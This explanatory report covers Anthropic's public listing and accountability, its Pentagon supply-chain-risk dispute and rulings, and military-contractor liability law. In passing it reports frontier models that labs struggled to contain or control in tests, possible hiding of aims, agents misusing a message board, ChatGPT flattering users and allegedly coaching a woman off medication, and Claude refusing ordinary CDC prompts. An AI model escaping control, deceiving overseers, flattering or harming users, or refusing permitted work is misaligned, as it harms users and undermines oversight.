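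Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic's managers to defer to the board on a dangerous release. OpenAI's safety committee has written authority to halt one under the company's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. The clearest power to stop a release at either company therefore came from a state official negotiating over OpenAI's restructuring, with little involvement from investors.

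### Shareholder suits and the public benefit

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Ghosts in the Machine's *ChatGPT Coached Her Off the Pills, Suit Says* (2026), a news briefing, summarizes TechCrunch's view that this status shields safety decisions from shareholder suits. If shareholders sued over sales lost to a delayed model, the directors could answer that the law requires them to consider more than profit.

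Directors of ordinary companies already have a good deal of freedom, because courts rarely second-guess an informed business decision. Public benefit corporation status matters most when a company is up for sale. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's very high offer even if they had thought him the wrong owner (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the public as well.

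The same freedom protects directors who choose speed. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a balancing decision stands if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and were not plainly irrational. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in a listed company they must hold 2% of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, $2 million was about 24,000 shares. A person harmed by a reckless release could still sue for the injury, but could not sue the directors for neglecting the public. Anthropic concedes on its website that this legal form makes directors directly accountable only to stockholders, and says it created the trust for that reason.

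Public benefit status gives no protection from suits over false disclosures.

### Do investors reward caution or speed?

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and now makes the larger steps depend on what the rest of the industry does. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going. Three months later, private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. The blog post *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that the company published a case for pausing AI on June 4, three days after confidentially submitting its draft filing for the listing. But Mowshowitz concludes from the public version of the filing, released in October, that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

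On November 18, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signers accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cite the dropped promise. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

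Anthropic had already given its main answer in February, when it argued that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace. This argument has some merit, since a developer that falls far behind loses customers and influence over industry standards. But a developer could defend almost any increase in speed this way, because it will nearly always have a less careful rival.

Investors were not put off. As of November 17, Anthropic was planning to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but it sold 980 million at $83. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the shares rose 17% on the first day, then closed at $88.91 on the second. They fell below the offer price within a week and recovered strongly by early December. AI stocks in general were volatile, so these movements are weak evidence of what investors thought of Anthropic's safety work.

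Anthropic has some financial reason to hurry. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments, mostly for computing, comes due in the twelve months after September. That is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic also tells investors that it needs to keep releasing models to compete and that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

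On the other hand, Anthropic could afford to slow down for a while. By Mowshowitz's account, it had $131 billion on hand before the sale and expected to keep about $117 billion from it. Accepting limits has also not always cost it much. It lost federal business in February after refusing some military uses, but Rijo's figures imply that its revenue grew from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second.

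Investors can't easily withdraw the money they have put into Anthropic, because selling their shares to another investor leaves the company's bank balance unchanged. A lower share price would make future fundraising more expensive and staff pay less attractive, but that takes time. Suppliers may have more leverage than shareholders. For example, Google and AMD hold non-voting stock but have also promised financing that depends on certain conditions. Zinner notes that having such contract rights is not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

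### What business customers can demand

More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each with Anthropic in the year to September, and about 250 of them spent over $10 million, according to Rijo. Customers of that size can negotiate, and they commonly ask a developer not to train on their data, to tell them promptly about security breaches, and to pay for copyright claims over a model's output. Many also want an outside auditor's report on the developer's security. These terms mostly protect the customer. A standard security audit might check who can log in to a server, but it won't test whether a model hides its aims from its developer.

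A customer that switches developers may need to change only a little code, because cloud services such as Amazon's Bedrock sell models from several developers. Retesting everything the customer has built around the old model is harder. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, only 11% of businesses had switched developers in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same developer.

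Customers who leave seem to care mostly about quality. Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth on unpopular models, a strong rival from OpenAI and problems with data retention. Data retention is a contract issue that business customers take seriously, but it concerns their own data. In the filing, Anthropic does warn of one political risk, that its dispute with the Pentagon could make customers delay purchases or ask for more protection in their contracts, as Nolan reports.

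There is no well-documented case of business customers making a frontier developer change how it tests or controls dangerous models. The nearest examples concern other matters. In 2023, after criticism from software developers, OpenAI stopped training on data sent through its programming interface unless the customer agreed. In April 2025, users complained that an update had made ChatGPT flatter them and agree with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said it would treat such behavior as a reason to block future launches.

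Customers can also press AI companies to be less cautious. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, an older model many users had grown attached to, then restored it for paying customers after they protested. GPT-4o is at issue in several of the injury suits against OpenAI, including one over a woman with epilepsy whose parents say it talked her into reducing her medication. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, asked in the Associated Press interview whether Anthropic and OpenAI would loosen their guardrails if Chinese models answered everything.

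### Employees who quit, protest or report

Employees know much more than customers, but companies have sometimes paid them to keep quiet. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for some were worth millions of dollars. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and released former staff from the promise. That July, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses and said it would not enforce them.

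In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many dangerous things an AI developer might do are legal. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators, and for permission to go public if that failed.

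California's SB 53, the incident reporting law that took effect in January 2026, grants part of this. A frontier developer may not punish certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company and give them monthly updates on their reports. An employee who sues over retaliation needs to show only that the report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

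The protection has some big gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may not be covered. It does not protect someone who goes to a journalist. A catastrophic risk is defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cost more than $1 billion, in a single incident. An OpenAI employee who saw agents misusing a message board in June 2026 might reasonably have doubted that this qualified.

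Anthropic's listing gave its employees, whatever their job, the federal protection that covers staff of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud. If Anthropic knew of a serious danger and misled investors about it, an employee could report that to the SEC, which pays rewards for tips that lead to large penalties.

Staff can also protest together, and in 2018 this worked. Thousands of Google employees objected to a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, about a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. Protests in 2026 achieved less. In February, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking their companies to refuse the military uses that Anthropic had refused. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March over the company's Pentagon deal. OpenAI added limits on domestic surveillance after criticism from staff and the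 public, but it kept the contract. Google agreed to classified work in April despite another staff letter. By then the Pentagon had several suppliers to choose from, so a refusal by one would have mattered less.

Employees don't always use their power to support oversight. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Stokel-Walker recounts that most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. Employees had a financial reason to want the crisis over, because a sale that would have let them cash in their shares was pending.

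On November 24, 2026, five days after Anthropic's listing, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The report said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

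The people who bought shares at the offering therefore learned this from anonymous staff, after they had paid. Anthropic's filing did warn that models might operate outside its control. Whether that warning was enough depends on what had already happened in the company's tests by November 19, which a court could find out if investors sued.

### Taxes, captive customers and security clearances

A state program has no shareholders, so nobody has to write a prospectus for it. Secret work can also reduce what a listed company discloses, because SEC rules forbid classified information in a registration statement. An investor in a company that builds models for a classified network might learn that the contract exists but not that the model failed.

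The customer for a military AI system is usually the military. If a government laboratory built the only system allowed on a secret network, the soldiers who used it could complain to their superiors but could not switch to a rival's. Congress could cut the funding, though legislators who wanted the capability might respond to a failure by spending more.

Employees would also find it harder to leave. A weapons designer who quits a secret program often needs a security clearance to get another job in the field, and the government decides who has one. AI researchers can currently leave more easily because private developers want the same skills and pay more for them. They would lose that option if the government took over the developers.

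## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a supplier that set limits on use

Anthropic sold its Claude models to the US military on the condition that they not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both limits. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security under two laws. A federal court in San Francisco struck down one declaration in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

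### From classified work to an ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. A Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then cleared it to support Top Secret work. From March 2025, national security users had their own version, Claude Gov, which they reached through other companies' platforms. That July, the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

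Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The military terms had included the two limits from the start, and the Pentagon had not identified Anthropic as a supply chain risk before March 2026.

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic's restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in emails that he thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary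 Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

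The Defense Production Act is a Korean War law that lets the president make companies accept defense orders and fill them first. It is unclear whether Hegseth could have used it to get what he wanted. Federal regulations let a company turn down an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its limits were such terms. Hegseth never invoked the Act, so no court had to decide. Lin later treated Hegseth's threat to invoke it as evidence against him, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it. A defender of Hegseth could answer that a supplier can be both, since one the government distrusts is most dangerous when the government depends on it.

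Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the formal findings on March 3, relying on a four-page memo by Michael. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

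The measures hurt Anthropic quickly. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies stopped doing business with it. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The government replied in court that the company's revenue was still growing. Lin gave this argument little weight because she had blocked the measures on March 26.

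### What a supplier can see

Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Lin accepted evidence that the company had no way to do that. Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. After that it can't read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. To change anything, it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before approving. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

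The two limits were therefore only a promise in a contract. If the Pentagon had broken that promise, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a journalist, a leaker or another contractor. It could then have complained, sued or declined to supply the next version, but classification might have kept it from getting the evidence. Anthropic's inability to see how the Pentagon used Claude also explains why Amodei could not say whether Claude had played a part in the airstrike on Iranian schoolchildren.

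Anthropic does have some influence before delivery, because it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority notes that this training had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. Lin describes one such case from 2025, in which the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. So a model can refuse a task in the field even if nobody at the company intended it. But training is a poor way to enforce a contract, because a prompt about a possible target may not reveal whether a human will review the decision before anyone fires.

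A supplier that can't see how the state uses its product can still ask, but when Anthropic apparently did, it went badly. On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic put into the court record media reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir, a defense contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor had raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

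The two courts interpreted this episode differently. Lin noted that nothing in the record showed what the executive was worried about, or that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to the use. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought the episode had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed, which gives other suppliers a reason not to ask how the Pentagon uses their products.

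### Two laws and two rulings

Congress wrote the supply chain laws for a different kind of danger, such as a foreign intelligence service hiding a flaw in equipment the military buys. The older provision, section 3252 of the military code, dates from 2010, and the broader one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, dates from 2018. The government had made little public use of either, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

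| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Warning to the supplier | No advance notice required, but the Pentagon must notify Congress | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless the need is urgent |
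| Earlier public use | None | One, in 2025, against Acronis, a Swiss firm with Russian ties |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit only |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: unlawful | September 25, 2026: lawful, by 2–1 |

Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252 and that Hegseth had gone far beyond the powers the section gave him. The section lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems, but it doesn't let the secretary forbid contractors to do unrelated business with that supplier. He was supposed to establish that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed which alternatives he had considered.

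By the time Lin ruled, the government had stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. It argued instead that Anthropic might hide a change in a future model, but conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI system. The Pentagon's stated distrust was all that still set Anthropic apart from its rivals. Lin did not think the government had acted as if it distrusted the company. She cited the threat to use the Defense Production Act, Michael's friendly email, and the government's later talks with Anthropic about using Mythos, the company's new model with strong hacking skills.

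The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, started from the wording of the 2018 Act. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, describes their reading. They took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Neither word requires a bad motive. A company that trains its model to refuse tasks controls how the product works and declines to allow some uses, so the definition can cover it. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but thought the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

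The majority also responded to the point that Anthropic can't change a model after delivery. It reasoned that the Pentagon will want newer versions, and Anthropic decides how each of them behaves. This is true, but it applies to every AI developer. On the majority's reading, Anthropic differs from other developers mainly because it told the Pentagon which uses it would not permit.

The two courts disagreed about the Constitution but not about section 3252. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

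### Speech or a contract term?

The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing a company for its opinions. Both courts agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech and that the government had harmed the company, so the question was whether the advocacy had led to the harm.

The majority concluded from the order of events that Amodei's refusal of the clause caused the supply chain risk designation. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had rewarded it with a contract. In January 2026, Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after he refused the clause. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) presents the majority's reasoning at length.

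Lin used the same history to reach the opposite conclusion. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, and the Pentagon had granted it security clearances and praised it. Hegseth threatened a designation only after newspapers had reported the argument, and he and Trump acted the day after Amodei's public statement. Michael also wrote in his memo that the company's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

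The timing can't settle this, because Amodei refused the clause and criticized the Pentagon in the same public statement. The memo is better evidence, and it helps Anthropic. In it, an official lists the company's press relations among his reasons for calling it a security risk, which is unusual. But he also lists Anthropic's insistence on its terms, and the Pentagon might well have dropped the company over those terms alone.

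The courts also reviewed different actions. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is obviously connected to a disputed Pentagon contract. Lin reviewed Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempted boycott as well. A dispute over a military contract term does not easily explain why the Department of Veterans Affairs had to stop using Claude.

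### The dissent

Judge Karen Henderson, the third member of the D.C. Circuit panel, would have ruled for Anthropic without reaching the constitutional questions. In the 2018 Act, "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions, and courts often read a general term in light of the specific ones before it. Henderson concluded that the phrase covers intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception, and that Congress did not mean it to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. A saboteur would be unlikely to tell the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow, as Anthropic had done.

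She also warned that, under the majority's reading, any supplier that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind count against the majority's reliance on a dictionary. One change in the text does support the majority. Congress wrote "an adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, and courts usually assume that such a change is deliberate. But "any person" describes who can create the risk, and Henderson's objection is about what that person must do.

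### A wartime ruling in April

The D.C. Circuit had already done much of the practical damage on April 8, when it refused Anthropic's March request to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act until the judges could rule on it. It did agree to hear the case quickly. The United States was at war with Iran, and according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology "during an active military conflict." Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision a resounding victory for military readiness.

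Put that way, the government almost had to win. A company can usually recover from lost sales, and no judge wants to be responsible for a failed military operation. But the comparison leaves out other suppliers and anyone a badly chosen use of AI might harm. Suspending the designation also would not have forced the Pentagon to use Claude, as Lin had made clear when she issued her own order in March.

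Henderson, who was also on the April panel, called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the oral argument six weeks later, according to Whitford (2026), *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*.

The delay hurt Anthropic in two ways. In early March the Pentagon had given its offices 180 days to remove Claude, and that period ended about three weeks before the court ruled. The delay also weakened Anthropic's complaint that it had not received the warning the 2018 Act normally requires before a designation. The Pentagon sent its supporting documents on March 19, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused in June to change his mind. The majority then held that any failure to give earlier notice was harmless, because Anthropic had since made its arguments and lost. The ruling apparently allows an agency to skip the required warning and correct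 the error later by having the same official consider and reject the supplier's arguments.

### Who should decide?

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic control. Voters can remove a president and Congress can stop paying for a war, but neither can dismiss the head of a software company. A supplier that forbids a lawful use replaces the judgment of elected officials with its own. The problem grows with the number of suppliers, because a commander might have to check one operation against several companies' policies, each open to interpretation by the company that wrote it. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. If that is accurate, the officers' objections are understandable.

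Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the appeal, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit's majority had the same worry, that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

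Anthropic replies that a lawful use can still be a bad idea. The developer has tested the model and knows how it fails. Aircraft makers tell air forces how much stress a wing can take, and nobody calls this a veto. Amodei presented both limits to Michael in roughly this way, as conclusions drawn from how the models behave rather than advice on running operations.

That argument works much better for weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic probably knows more than the Pentagon about whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, because that is a technical question. An AI company has no special authority on the political question of how closely a government should watch its own citizens. Anthropic did raise a technical concern, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But its main objection was that surveillance law has fallen behind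 AI, and the usual remedy for that is a new law.

Anthropic never claimed that the Pentagon had to buy Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The democratic argument fully justifies ending the contract, but it does much less to justify labeling the company a security threat or telling other businesses to avoid it. The Pentagon's best reason for going further is that contractors had built Claude into their own products, so it could have stayed in military systems after the contract ended. The majority accepted that the secretary could make a clean break instead of examining every contractor's use. That reasoning applies to work for the Pentagon, but not to Hegseth's wider boycott.

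The strongest objection to the designation is its effect on other suppliers. If a company can lose its federal business for saying that its model isn't ready, its rivals will be less willing to admit the same thing, and the Pentagon will know less about what it is buying. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies told her that the measures would discourage professional debate about the risks. These groups had taken a side, and nobody can count the warnings that companies withhold, but the incentive to withhold them is clear.

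### What rival developers accepted

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said it had similar limits and would rely on technical safeguards and cleared staff to uphold them. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei described the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater." He had a commercial interest in saying so, but his company's experience suggests that a supplier has trouble checking anything on a classified network.

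Google went further in one respect by agreeing to adjust its safety settings on request. Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use" already applied to every new AI contract when Google and the other companies signed in April and May. How much each company gave up is unclear, because much of the wording is secret.

Anthropic's refusal delayed the Pentagon, cost it some money, and probably deprived it of a very good model, but the Pentagon still obtained AI without Anthropic's conditions. The refusal also led to a lawsuit by Anthropic, in which the government had to hand over Michael's memo and the emails. As a result, the public learned much more about this negotiation than about any of the agreements other companies reached.

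### The appeals

A week after Lin's ruling, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklisting despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). The government had earlier appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. That court paused the appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

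On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one is likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favoring the executive branch. Three cases are a thin basis for a forecast, though the panel's split and its conflict with Lin on the Constitution also help Anthropic.

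The case was still open in November. Unless a court intervenes, Anthropic can't supply Claude to the Pentagon or to contractors for their Pentagon work. Lin's ruling allows civilian agencies to use it.

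## The Bagram bombing case: when military contractors can be sued

Anthropic went to court to protect its own business with the government. Someone injured by a supplier's work for the military may be unable to get a court to hear the claim at all. The Supreme Court made its main recent ruling on this question in April 2026, in a case about a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. The Army had mostly blamed a contractor, Fluor, and six of the nine justices let an injured soldier sue the company.

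### The attack and the Army's investigation

Early on November 12, 2016, shortly before a Veterans Day race at Bagram Airfield, Army specialist Winston Hencely and others noticed a man walking toward the crowd. Hencely, who was 20, confronted him. The man set off an explosive vest, killing himself and five others and wounding 17. The blast fractured Hencely's skull and left him permanently disabled. The Army concluded that he had probably prevented a much worse attack.

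The bomber, Ahmad Nayeb, was an Afghan who worked nights at the base's vehicle yard for a Fluor subcontractor. Fluor provided services at Bagram such as food, laundry and vehicle maintenance. The Army required it to hire as many Afghans as possible, hoping jobs would help stabilize the country. Base rules required Fluor to escort workers like Nayeb everywhere except at their workplace and keep them in constant view.

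The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) summarizes what the Army's investigators found. Fluor's supervisors had little idea who was responsible for Nayeb. The company kept him on although he slept at work and left his post without permission. It also let him borrow tools he didn't need for his job, which he used to build the bomb on the base. After his last shift, nobody from Fluor escorted him to the exit, and he walked around for nearly an hour before Hencely stopped him. The investigators called Fluor's "complacency and its lack of reasonable supervision" the primary contributing factor.

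The Army had made mistakes too. The Fourth Circuit's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2024), an earlier appeals court ruling in the same case, recounts that the Army knew Nayeb had belonged to the Taliban. It sponsored him for the job because it believed he had left the group, and never told Fluor about his past. In a security interview eight months before the attack, he gave answers that investigators later described as coached. The night before the bombing, the military had intelligence that an attack was imminent. Fluor had offered to supervise Afghan employees more closely at their workplaces, but the Army thought this would cost too much.

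Within weeks of the bombing, the Army began requiring escorts for Afghan employees even at their workplaces, and it stopped letting Afghans escort one another. The Army found that Fluor had broken its contract but did not cancel it. Fluor still has a lot of government work. In October 2026 one of its subsidiaries received a $2.41 billion modification to a Navy contract, according to Morningstar's *Fluor Unit Gets $2.41 Billion Navy Contract Modification* (2026). As the customer, the government had evidence of the breach and the power to take its business elsewhere, but it kept doing business with Fluor.

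Hencely's lawyers received only a heavily redacted copy of the Army's report. The trial judge declined to decide whether the report could be used as evidence, because neither the court nor the parties had seen anything close to a complete version. The Army, which shared the blame, therefore controlled much of the best evidence against Fluor.

### Why Hencely could not sue the Army

The main obstacle was the Feres doctrine, from the Supreme Court's 1950 ruling in *Feres v. United States*. Rudolph Feres, a soldier, died in a barracks fire, and his widow claimed the Army had been careless about the building's heating. In a companion case, Army surgeons had left a towel inside a soldier's abdomen. The Court held that the government is not liable under the Federal Tort Claims Act for injuries that arise out of military service.

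The Act does not say this explicitly. The justices reasoned that soldiers already receive disability and death benefits without having to prove fault, and that Congress probably did not want a soldier's relationship with the Army to depend on the law of the state where he was posted. In later cases the Court added that lawsuits against superiors could damage discipline. Critics, including some conservative justices, have argued that the Court invented this exception to the Act. In 2019 Congress let service members claim compensation for military medical malpractice, but the Pentagon decides those claims itself.

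Even without *Feres*, the Act's exceptions for combat and for injuries abroad would probably have blocked a suit against the Army. Hencely instead sued Fluor in 2019 in federal court in South Carolina, where two of its subsidiaries are located. He claimed that Fluor had been negligent in supervising Nayeb, lending him tools and keeping him employed. He also sued for breach of contract, but the courts held that he had no right to enforce Fluor's contract with the Army.

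He lost in two courts without a trial. The Fourth Circuit held that federal law preempts, or overrides, state tort law when a contractor takes part in combat activities under military command, even if the contractor disobeyed the military. The judges based this rule partly on a Supreme Court decision about a helicopter.

### The helicopter escape hatch

In April 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. David Boyle, the copilot, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing among other things that the escape hatch opened outward, so water pressure held it shut once the helicopter was submerged. A jury awarded him $725,000.

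In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect under state law if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about any dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

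The majority started from the discretionary function exception, which bars suits against the government over its policy choices. Choosing a helicopter design can be such a choice, because it means trading safety against other military goals. If the manufacturer had to pay damages for the same choice, it would raise its prices and the government would end up paying anyway. The requirements about specifications ensure that an official actually considered the feature. Without the duty to warn, a manufacturer would have a reason to hide a danger, since it might lose the contract by telling the government and staying quiet would not make it liable.

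The majority also gave examples of suits that could go ahead. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no particular interest in which way the hatch opens, and the manufacturer isn't protected from a suit over it. The same applies if the government orders an air conditioner with a certain cooling capacity but leaves the construction to the manufacturer. State law can then require a safety feature, because the manufacturer can include it and still fulfill the contract.

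Boyle's father had proposed a narrower defense that would have protected a manufacturer only if it had little part in the design, or if it had warned the government of the risks, disclosed any alternatives it reasonably knew of, and received clear authorization to go ahead. The majority thought this would discourage contractors from helping with design. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, worried that the government's approval might be a "rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect. He also noted that the majority's defense would apply to claims by bystanders, such as children on a beach where the helicopter might have crashed.

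### Following orders is a defense, not an immunity

An older rule protects contractors that provide services or do construction. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a company had built dikes in the Missouri River for the government, and the redirected water washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable, because the government had validly authorized the work and the company had stayed within its instructions.

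Contractors came to call this "derivative sovereign immunity," implying that the government's own protection extended to them. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that description in *GEO Group v. Menocal* in February 2026. GEO runs an immigration detention center in Colorado. Alejandro Menocal, a former detainee, sued in 2014 on behalf of people held there. He alleged that GEO made detainees clean common areas for free or face up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and that it paid them $1 a day for other work. GEO said that the government had authorized these policies, but the trial judge found nothing in the contract that required GEO to adopt them.

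The question was whether GEO could appeal that finding before trial. A defendant with immunity usually can, because immunity is a right not to face trial. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that *Yearsley* gives a contractor only a defense, because it protects those who acted lawfully and within their instructions. Contractors don't share the government's own immunity. GEO therefore has to wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* (Gibson Dunn, 2026) notes, however, that a contractor can still ask for special permission to appeal early.

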